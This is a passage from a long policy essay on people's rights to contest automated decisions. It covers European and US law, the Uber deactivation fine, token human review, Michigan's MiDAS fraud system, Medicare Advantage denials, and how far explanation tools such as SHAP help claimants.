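The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban see merit in a right to contest decisions by AI, even against private companies. They start from the principle that people should be able to challenge decisions that significantly affect them, which they regard as central to the rule of law. Software now influences hiring, benefits, imprisonment and the removal of online speech, and it can be hard to challenge because its workings are obscure and people tend to trust a machine's output over the person who disputes it.

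American proposals for regulating automated decisions have mostly favoured system-wide measures like impact assessments and audits. European law combines such measures with individual rights. There is a good case for both, since an audit alone does not reopen anyone's claim.

The objection to individual challenges is that they are slow and expensive, and operators automate to save time and money. Kaminski and Urban therefore look at existing schemes in which private companies handle large numbers of disputes. They sort these schemes into four archetypes by whether the law sets the procedure through detailed rules or a broad standard, and whether it also gives the person a substantive right to a particular result.

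| How the law describes the challenge | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | US copyright takedowns | US credit card billing disputes |
| Broad standard | The right to contest in European data protection law | Europe's "right to be forgotten" |

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act sets out precise steps for handling copyright complaints without requiring the platform to decide who is right. A platform that wants protection from liability removes material when a copyright holder complains. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the platform must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright holder sues.

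The Fair Credit Billing Act lists the errors that a cardholder can dispute and gives her 60 days to do so. The card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it cannot try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The company goes without the money while the dispute is open, so it has a reason to answer quickly.

The European examples leave more to judgment. A person who wants a search engine to stop linking her name to an old story has a substantive claim, but the company must balance it against the public's interest in finding the story. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to contest them, but does not specify a deadline, a form of hearing or a test for success.

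The billing scheme would suit the housing claimant best. It would give the office a deadline and keep her rent paid until the office answered, much as *Goldberg* kept welfare payments going. The scheme would be harder to apply to a new claim, because there is no existing payment to continue, and a claimant who has never been entitled may not be able to pay the money back.

### Four choices in current law

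Laws that let people challenge automated decisions differ in what triggers the right, who must respond and how, and whether the person can take the dispute to an outside body. Some offer less than a full appeal.

| Law | Trigger | Who owes the duty | What the person can get | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation responsible for the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest, where contract or consent permits the decision | Data protection authority or court |
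| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation responsible for the decision | Information, a chance to contest, and human intervention | Information regulator or court |
| EU Digital Services Act | Removing content, suspending an account and similar decisions, automated or not | Online platforms, except small ones | A free internal complaint that software alone cannot decide | Certified dispute body or court |
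| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The organisation using the system | An explanation | Market surveillance authority |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | The labour platform | An explanation and human review | National authority or court |
| California's privacy rules | A significant decision in which software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment | Businesses under the state's privacy law | An opt-out, or an appeal to a human instead | State privacy agency or attorney general |

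The trigger matters most, because a person whose case falls outside it gets nothing from the rest of the law. Article 22 of the GDPR begins with a general ban on solely automated decisions that have serious effects. It then allows them where a contract makes them necessary, legislation authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. As Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out, only the contract and consent exceptions explicitly carry a right to contest the decision with a human being. Legislation that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. A housing office will usually rely on legislation, so its claimants may have to look there for an appeal rather than in Article 22.

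The UK's 2025 Act departs from the EU approach by generally allowing an organisation to automate significant decisions based on its own legitimate interests, with tighter limits for sensitive data. The organisation must tell people about the decisions and give them a way to contest them that includes human review. Mills & Reeve call this framework more permissive, but doubt that it would have made Uber's treatment of its drivers lawful. The UK approach depends more on appeals than the EU's because it permits more automated decisions and relies on people to object to the bad ones.

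It can also be hard to tell whether an effect is significant when decisions are small and frequent. In a Dutch collective claim, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. A single low fare hardly matters, but a driver's income is made up of thousands of fares. If the claim succeeds, someone will have to work out how drivers could contest decisions that arrive every few minutes. Drivers would probably need to challenge the pattern of decisions rather than each one.

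It is hard to say who owes the duty when one company produces a score and another acts on it. A German lender refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for details, it disclosed the score and an outline of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had refused the loan.

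The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the score, because the agency could have said it only supplied information and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

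The SCHUFA ruling helps people when a decision about them depends on a score bought from another company, but the Court did not say how strongly the score must influence the decision. If a housing office buys fraud scores from a supplier and follows every one, the supplier has probably made the decisions. If caseworkers check the files and depart from one score in five, a court could reasonably rule either way.

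Whether a business offers an opt-out or an appeal can change who uses the right. California's rules give people a right to opt out of automated technology for decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing. A business can generally avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. An applicant must decide whether to opt out before she knows the result, but she can wait for the result before deciding whether to appeal. Appeals therefore make better use of what the losing party knows, as in Shavell's account, but they don't help someone who objects to being judged by a machine at all.

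Article 86 of the AI Act offers the least to a person who wants to appeal. She can ask what part the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were, but she is not entitled to a new decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for this right and for most duties on high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed those duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter, in a section on remedies, so postponing the duties does not obviously postpone the right. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, so if the rules that define those systems do not yet apply, an operator can argue that the right does not yet apply either.

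The Platform Work Directive goes much further for people who find work through apps. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by a compliance vendor, sets out the main provisions. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give reasons, and in principle it has two weeks to reply in writing to a request for review. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so its practical effect will depend on each country's law.

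The Digital Services Act is unusual because it lets people complain both when a platform removes their post and when it leaves up a post they reported. A housing scheme has no equivalent of the person who reported the post, so nobody appeals against an overpayment. After the internal complaint, a user can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage with this body in good faith but does not have to accept the result, so the body restrains the platform less than one that could order a reversal.

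American states tend to leave outside enforcement to a public authority. Colorado's 2024 AI statute required an opportunity to appeal when AI was a "substantial factor" in an adverse decision about matters such as work, housing or insurance, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Colorado's lawmakers returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how to draft broad conditions for appeal than as a guide to companies' current obligations in the state.

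### The fine against Uber

The most prominent use of Article 22 began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint, expanded in 2021, covered the information Uber gave drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated with the CNIL's cooperation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

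The Dutch authority's findings concern incidents between 2018 and 2022. Its summary, in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes software that temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed. The authority concluded that these decisions were fully automated and so broke the ban in Article 22, and that Uber had told drivers less about them than Article 13 requires. It found that Uber had since stopped both violations.

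The suspicions of fraud could arise from ordinary driving. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the examples of a driver who seemed to have taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare and one who seemed to have accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. A driver might have an innocent explanation for either, such as a closed road or a passenger who asked for another route, but software that uses only map data has no way to get that explanation from the driver.

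Uber disputes an important part of this account. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions. It considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated across Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it does not show how many people lost work because of the software. A court may have to resolve the factual dispute over whether Uber automated permanent deactivations.

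The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which the trade news site PPC Land puts at about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. The maximum fine is 4% of turnover, or about 1.78 billion euros on that figure. Uber was fined 1.85%, a little under half of the maximum. The same complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023 and 290 million in 2024 for other breaches.

A fine calculated from turnover, like Uber's, can restrain an operator even if very few people complain. The operator in the earlier housing example could save money by discouraging appeals, but discouraging complaints would not have reduced Uber's fine proportionately. Complaints from 171 drivers were enough to start the investigation.

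The decision is much weaker as a remedy for the drivers. It came six years after the complaint, and the fine does not compensate anyone for lost fares. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the drivers, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that almost 40% of the total value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

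The rule behind the fine may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. PPC Land suggests that the authority would have analysed the case differently under that text. The change would make the right to contest more important, because fewer people could object that software should not have made the decision.

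### When a person only confirms the result

Uber's case depended on the authority's finding that no person was involved. Another operator could try to avoid the same result by adding a human reviewer. Suppose the housing office has a clerk look at each refusal that its system recommends and press a button to confirm it. If that counts as human involvement, the claimant loses any right that applies only to solely automated decisions.

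An operator can save a lot by having a clerk confirm each refusal if this removes the right to appeal. In the earlier example, appeals cost the operator an average of 300 for each wrong refusal when half of the wrongly refused claimants appealed. If 100 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, appeals cost 30,000. A clerk paid 30 an hour who spends two minutes confirming each of the 1,000 refusals costs 1,000. The operator therefore saves 29,000, even though the clerk prevents no wrong refusals.

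Courts have already had to decide whether a human reviewer's involvement means that a decision is not fully automated. Drivers from several countries sued Uber in the Netherlands over deactivations for alleged fraud. The law firm Burges Salmon reported Uber's defence that every decision had gone through a manual review. In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted a defence of this kind because members of a specialist team had made the decisions. In April 2023 the city's court of appeal disagreed. It considered the reviewers' involvement little more than symbolic, since Uber had not shown what qualifications they had and they had not spoken to the drivers.

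UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes another Amsterdam ruling, from April 2021, in which the district court treated a group of deactivations as solely automated and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts. The ruling is weaker evidence than it looks because it was a default judgment. Uber had not appeared to defend the claim, so the court never tested the argument about manual review that had succeeded a month earlier.

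Lawmakers and regulators have tried to close the gap by defining human involvement more strictly. Under the UK's 2025 Act, the test is whether the involvement was "meaningful". California's rules require a person who can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Under the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance, as summarised by PPC Land, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. These definitions help, but a claimant cannot tell from a refusal letter how long the clerk spent on her file. The operator has that evidence, and the claimant may need to sue to get it.

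Kaamel argues that an automated decision is still automated even if a person later reviews it on appeal. This seems right, since a driver suspended by software on Monday and reinstated by a person on Friday has still lost four days' work. If a later appeal took the first decision outside Article 22, an operator could escape the ban by offering a review that few people used.

If a law covers decisions that software supports or materially influences, the operator gains nothing by having a token clerk confirm the output, because the software has still shaped the result. But such a law may cover too much. A caseworker who uses a spreadsheet to add up a claimant's income has also relied on software, and few people would call her decision automated. Someone must decide how much influence is enough, as in SCHUFA's case, and the operator again knows more than the claimant about how much influence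 the software had.

The Digital Services Act avoids the problem by basing the right to complain on what happened to the user. Users can complain about an account suspension whether a moderator or a program made the decision. A housing scheme could likewise allow an appeal against every refusal, so neither the claimant nor the tribunal would have to establish what the clerk did before the appeal could begin. This would cost more, because claimants could also appeal against decisions people made without software. But many benefit schemes already allow those appeals, and keeping the existing right when the office automates may be their cheapest option.

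## Notice, cost and who appeals

Even if a housing scheme lets claimants appeal every refusal, someone wrongly refused may never do so. To appeal, she has to learn that the office has made a decision and, if the use of software affects her rights, that software played a part. She has to recognise the mistake, act before the deadline, and find the time and money to argue her case. She also has to be willing to challenge an office that may decide her next claim.

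Suppose the office wrongly refuses 100 claimants. Eighty read and understand the letter, 56 of those realise that the office has made a mistake, 42 of those are still in time, 30 of those can afford to appeal, and 27 of those are not too frightened to do it. At most 30% of the people who reach a stage drop out there, but 73 of the 100 drop out overall. If the office rewrote its letter so that everyone understood it, and changed nothing else, only about 34 would appeal.

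In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan sort obstacles of this kind into learning costs (such as working out what the letter means), compliance costs (such as collecting bank statements) and psychological costs (such as fear of the office). They argue that these burdens often result from political choices and are hardest on people with the least money, health or education.

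### What a usable notice contains

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports the recommendations of a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers on government AI. They wanted notice that people could understand and act on, and that disclosed when an automated process had decided the case in whole or in part. They also wanted people to be able to raise relevant facts that the process had left out. If the legal test for a benefit is medical necessity, an applicant should be able to prove it with evidence the software did not use.

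People also need to know which facts the authority relied on, because they can't correct a wrong record unless they know which one was used. In *Contestability*, Bellovin gives the example of Walter Barry. Michigan refused him public assistance because a database wrongly showed an outstanding felony warrant against him. He and others sued and won on due process grounds.

A usable letter to the housing claimant would therefore contain:

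- the decision, the date it takes effect and the amount she will lose;
- the part that software played, and whether a person checked the result;
- the facts about her that the office used, and where it got each of them;
- the rule it applied and why it thinks she fails it, which is hard to explain when a learned system made the decision;
- how to appeal, the deadline and any fee, and whether her payments continue in the meantime;
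- the name of someone who can help her for free.

The letter also has to reach her. If the office posts it to an online account that she stopped using last year, the deadline may pass before she knows there is anything to appeal.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency applied it to old claims as well as new ones. Some of the disputed claims dated from 2007 because of a six-year "look back", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

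Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer had reason to check. The questionnaires did not explain why the agency suspected the claimants, and if they did not answer within ten days, the agency could find fraud by default. Theresa Martin, who had collected benefits in 2013, told Northern Express, a local weekly, that she "pretty much got a bill in the mail" for almost $9,000. The agency later cleared her.

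The state auditor concluded in April 2016 that the agency had not properly notified people it accused of fraud in 2014, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). When people did appeal, the fraud finding survived in only 8% of cases. But the agency kept the system running for nearly two years. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, so it was gaining money from people who had missed their chance to appeal.

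The published error figures refer to different groups. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state found 93% of the findings it had reviewed by then to be wrong. If the same rate held for every case, almost 50,000 accusations would have been false. STPP (2024), a technology policy programme at the University of Michigan, reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. Both figures are far above the number of people who appealed successfully at the time.

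One lawsuit, which the agency settled in 2017, led it to re-examine old fraud findings. A lawyer in the case expected more than 35,000 people to have theirs reversed. Another, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 and sought compensation for people whose wages and tax refunds the state had seized. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing started when the state seized the property, not when the agency gave its earlier notice. In 2022 the court allowed the claimants to seek damages for violations of their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million that October. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval fifteen months later and that the state admitted it had failed to have a person check the computer's conclusions.

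### Medicare Advantage denials

Americans aged 65 and over can get their public health cover through private insurers, under a programme called Medicare Advantage. The insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Some use predictive software in this process, but the national figures on how people respond to denials do not separate automated denials from human ones.

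The health policy organisation KFF analysed the data the insurers reported for 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) studied requests for post-hospital care that 19 insurers processed in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) gives the results for nursing facilities. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two kinds of hospital, and Healthcare Dive supplies some of the rates for those hospitals.

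| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | More than half | About a third | 43% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | Almost two thirds | About a third | 36% |

The first row covers 4.1 million full or partial denials. Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of them and got about 380,000 at least partly overturned. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or more. Those denials were probably correct more often than the appealed ones, as we would expect if patients and doctors choose sensibly which denials to appeal. But if only 10.5% of the unappealed denials were wrong, there were as many unchallenged mistakes as mistakes corrected on appeal.

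A doctor may supply a missing document on appeal, so an overturned denial does not prove that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems. That may be right, but insurers can add to those problems. In April 2022 naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that handles coverage requests for several insurers, told its customer service staff not to guide providers through the questions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

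UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing facility appeals and overturned the denial in 99.7% of them. Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall rate largely to UnitedHealth, but the rate for the other insurers works out to about 92%. More than four fifths of the nursing facility denials were never appealed, so an insurer that overturns nearly every denial on appeal can still avoid paying for most of the care it refused.

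KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025. This figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it does not necessarily represent a fall from the earlier 80.7%. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so the number of people who did not appeal cannot be calculated from these figures.

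### The dispute over nH Predict

naviHealth also owns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care she will need. In November 2023 patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment for nursing facility stays. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from a newsletter critical of insurers, recounts the lead case. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

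UnitedHealthcare told the Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors make every coverage decision and that staff use the program to plan a patient's care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). No court has yet decided which account is right.

Two widely repeated figures, a 90% error rate and a 0.2% appeal rate, are allegations in the patients' complaint. The 90% figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, so even if accurate, it does not measure how often the program's predictions were wrong. The inspector general found that insurers overturned 97% of appealed naviHealth denials, but those were refusals to admit patients to nursing facilities, whereas the lawsuit is about ending stays that had already begun.

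The evidence that denials rose after naviHealth became involved is also less direct than it looks. According to Healthcare Dive, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. That rate includes care in rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where the company says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary when the court considered the point.

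Senate investigators found that, by December 2022, UnitedHealthcare had a working group studying whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and get overturned. An insurer could use such predictions to correct mistakes early or to be harsher towards people unlikely to appeal. The finding does not show which use the company intended.

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit because no plaintiff had completed Medicare's appeal process and some had never appealed, according to Becker's *UnitedHealth wants Medicare Advantage algorithm denials suit tossed*. The patients replied that the process was futile. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim excused them from completing it. He found that federal law barred most of their claims, but he let them pursue two contract claims based on the insurer's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the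 decisions.

Lawyers defending another insurer, Humana, in a similar case argued instead that appealing was not futile, because the patients suing Humana had won appeals (*Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority*, 2025). That is a fair reply if a win settles the matter, but a patient may win and receive a new notice ending her cover the following week. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) have asked UnitedHealthcare how often this happens.

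In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) exempts the source code and data, and does not decide whether the program makes coverage decisions. Under the timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began.

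### A compulsory first review

Since 2013, people in Britain have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to look again at most benefit decisions before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. The department calls this mandatory reconsideration. To reach the tribunal, a claimant therefore has to object twice, normally within a month of each decision.

Tribunals received about 500,000 social security appeals in 2012–13 and little more than 100,000 in 2014–15. The number fell partly because the department corrected some mistakes itself and reassessed fewer sick and disabled people. But some claimants must have taken the decision as final when the department refused them a second time. Many of them might have won, since tribunals found for the claimant in about three quarters of hearings on the main disability benefit in 2019–20. In 2017 the department disclosed that it had been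 assessing its staff against a target of upholding 80% of original decisions.

Whether an internal review stage helps depends on how many mistakes it corrects and how many people it discourages from appealing. Suppose 400 wrongly refused people object, and a tribunal would correct 75% of the refusals it hears. Direct appeals would correct 300. If an internal reviewer first corrects 20%, or 80 cases, the tribunal must correct another 220 to reach the same total, so no more than about 8% of the remaining 320 people can drop out. If the reviewer corrects 60%, half of the remaining 160 people could drop out and the total would still be 300.

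Officials, not machine-learning systems, made most of these British decisions. But an office that automates its refusals could easily require an internal review before an appeal, which costs it little and reduces the number of cases that reach an independent reviewer.

### Appeals against property valuations

Many American counties value homes for property tax with statistical models, which fit a formula to recent sales and apply it to every house. An owner who thinks the result is too high can appeal. The errors affect some groups more than others. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard used data on 118 million homes and found that Black and Hispanic residents bore a tax burden 10–13% higher than white residents for the same public services.

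Appeals do not necessarily reduce this gap. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, the same study found that minority owners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win when they did, and got smaller reductions when they won. The *Chicago Tribune*'s 2017 investigation *The Tax Divide* found that the county overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones and that appeals made the disparity worse.

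Even a correct appeal can have this effect, because a local authority usually sets the total it wants to raise and divides it among properties in proportion to their value. Suppose it needs 10,000 from two houses, one worth 200,000 and the other 800,000. The owners should pay 2,000 and 8,000. The model overvalues both houses by 10%, which leaves their shares unchanged. The owner of the expensive house then hires a lawyer, and the tribunal reduces her valuation to the correct figure. She now pays about 7,843 and her neighbour pays about 2,157.

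The authority collects 10,000 whether or not an appeal succeeds, so reversals give it little financial reason to improve the model. A housing office has more reason, because it has to pay a successful claimant. If the authority did use successful appeals to find faults in the model, it would learn mostly about houses whose owners had the time to compare valuations or the money to pay an adviser.

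### People who never meet the system

Some wealthier people don't need to appeal because they avoid automated treatment. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque (2024) uses the title phrase to mean an unearned ability to bypass AI and deal with a person instead. She repeats a parent's account of child welfare software that flags families who use publicly funded mental health care but has no records of those who pay a private therapist. She also argues that prominent social media users get human review, while ordinary users' posts go through cruder automated moderation.

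If Lévesque is right, a system may make most of its mistakes about people who are poorly equipped to report them. If families with lawyers were subject to the same child welfare scores, the agency would probably hear better-prepared objections. Property tax is different because owners of expensive houses are subject to the model and use appeals to lower their assessments. Lévesque accepts that her division between people who can and cannot avoid AI does not always follow class or race, and that its boundaries need more research.

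### Making it easier to appeal

An operator could review adverse decisions without waiting for anyone to object. Michigan's re-examination of its fraud findings is the best evidence here that such reviews reach people whom appeals miss. By the time of the 2017 settlement, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 findings were false, including many against people who had missed the appeal deadline. But reviewing every adverse decision is expensive. If Medicare Advantage insurers had reviewed every denial in 2024, they would have reviewed almost nine times as many as they did.

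Medicare Advantage already has a more limited version. When an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, though someone still has to file the first appeal. In KFF's 2025 figures, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials, compared with 47% and 43% in the other two kinds of insurance, which have no automatic outside medical review. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of independent review makes insurers take the first appeal more seriously. The higher rate fits the theory of restraint, but patients and treatments also differ across the three kinds of insurance.

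Representatives can help with deadlines and evidence, but it is less clear how much they improve the result. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak (2012) offered free representation by Harvard law students to a random selection of people with pending appeals over unemployment benefits. The offer did not clearly raise their chances of winning, and it delayed their cases. Everyone who took part had already appealed, so the experiment could not measure how many more people would appeal with help from the start. Advisers who seek out people who seldom appeal would probably do more good than lawyers paid from tax savings, who have a reason to prefer clients with expensive houses.

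Paying a benefit during an appeal removes the cost of waiting. Without these payments, the housing claimant who receives 800 a month would have to find 4,800 for rent during a six-month wait. In *Connor* (2020), England's High Court considered a sickness benefit that people could receive while appealing to a tribunal but not during the department's own review, which they had to complete first. The court ruled against making the review compulsory for these claimants because the judge considered it a disproportionate barrier to the tribunal.

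However, someone whom the office rightly refused could also appeal just to collect six more months of benefit. Making every unsuccessful appellant repay the money would discourage this, but would also deter people with good cases who are unsure of winning. A scheme could instead limit repayment to people who knew their appeal had no basis. The office would then bear the cost of other unsuccessful appeals and, like a card company with a disputed bill, would want to decide them quickly.

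## Giving reasons for the decision of a learned system

A claimant who appeals has to argue that the office was wrong about something in particular. If the refusal letter gives no reasons, she can only guess what that was. Suppose instead that the office explains that it took the man at her address for her partner because they share a bank account. She can reply that they opened the account only to pay the electricity bill. The reviewer can read the bank statements and also ask whether a shared account is good evidence of a relationship.

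Giving reasons also commits the office to treating like cases alike. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer (1995) argued in *Giving Reasons* that a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. If the office refuses one claimant because of a shared account, it implies that a shared account counts against everyone in her position, and the next claimant can hold the office to that rule.

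An explanation sometimes reveals that a decision was made on indefensible grounds. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man whose loan application was rejected automatically. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

### Holding an authority to the grounds it gave

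In the early 1940s a utility holding company needed approval from the US Securities and Exchange Commission to reorganise. The company's managers had bought some of its preferred shares while the reorganisation was under way. The Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, reasoning that courts had long forbidden managers to trade in this way. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) the Supreme Court found that courts had not forbidden it. The Commission's lawyers offered a better argument, drawn from its experience of reorganisations, but the Court would not consider it because the order had to be judged on the grounds the Commission gave when it issued the order.

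The managers gained little from winning, because the Commission issued the same order again, this time relying on its own experience and its statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A party who wins under the *Chenery* rule may therefore still get the same result. The rule requires the agency itself to think through a ground for its decision and take responsibility for it, so its lawyers can't supply one later.

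English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes do, including the homelessness legislation in *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). A man who had left Greece with his family applied to the council for housing, saying that relatives there had harassed them. The council refused, writing that it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. After the man went to court, a council officer swore that he had believed the story but thought the family could reasonably have stayed where they were. The Court of Appeal quashed the refusal. An authority may use later evidence to clarify its reasons, but not normally to replace them.

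These rules matter more when software makes the decision, because the operator can easily produce new explanations after the claimant appeals, by running an explanation tool or having a language model draft another letter. If the *Ermakov* standard applied, the housing office would have to record its ground at the time of the refusal and defend that ground on appeal. But if it recorded only a score of 0.83, the reviewer would have no stated ground to test.

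### One refused loan

A score can come with reasons. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, describes a very simple credit model in which each applicant starts with 800 points and loses 25 for every late payment or credit inquiry. An applicant with four late payments and no inquiries has 700 points. If the lender's cut-off is 720, she knows she needs to disprove only one late payment.

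Pasquale then imagines a lender that uses a learned system. The lender has 500 pieces of data on each of 100,000 past borrowers, of whom 80,000 repaid on time, 10,000 paid late and 10,000 defaulted. The data include the websites they visited, the food they bought, their music playlists, and their voting and arrest records. The lender collects the same data about an applicant called Alice. It deletes one item, her fifty visits to a newspaper's website in a single day, because it assumes her browser had a glitch.

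Suppose the standard for a loan is that the lender refuses only people who are unlikely to repay, and the lender refuses Alice. If she asks why, she could be asking what caused the model's output, why it is defensible to use this model on anyone, or why refusing her is right under that standard. People call the answer to any of these questions an "explanation", so an operator can easily answer one and appear to have answered another.

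The usual technical answer is a feature-importance list, which gives each piece of data a share of the result. SHAP, a widely used tool, calculates these shares by adding the pieces of data one at a time, in different orders, and averaging the change each one makes. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. For simplicity, suppose also that only two kinds of data affect Alice's result.

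| What the model knows about Alice | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Her groceries only | 12% |
| Her playlists only | 12% |
| Both | 24% |

Alice's groceries add 2 points if the tool puts them in first and 12 points if it puts them in second, so their share is (2 + 12)/2 = 7. Her playlists also get 7. The two shares add up to the 14-point difference between the average applicant's risk and hers, as they should.

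Even as an account of what caused the output, the list is incomplete. Without the grocery data, Alice's risk would have been 12% and she would have got the loan. From the list, she would naturally subtract 7 from 24 and conclude that her risk would have been 17% and the lender would still have refused her. The model reacted mostly to the combination of groceries and playlists, and the list divides the effect of that combination evenly between the two.

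The list also doesn't show that the lender should be using this model. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat that as a question about everyone the model might be used on, which experts have to answer by examining its track record, its fairness and whether what it predicts suits the decision. The last is easy to overlook. Pasquale points out that a borrower who pays a lot of interest and late fees may be more profitable than most, even if she eventually defaults. A model trained to find profitable borrowers could therefore be very accurate and still be the wrong model for deciding who is likely to repay.

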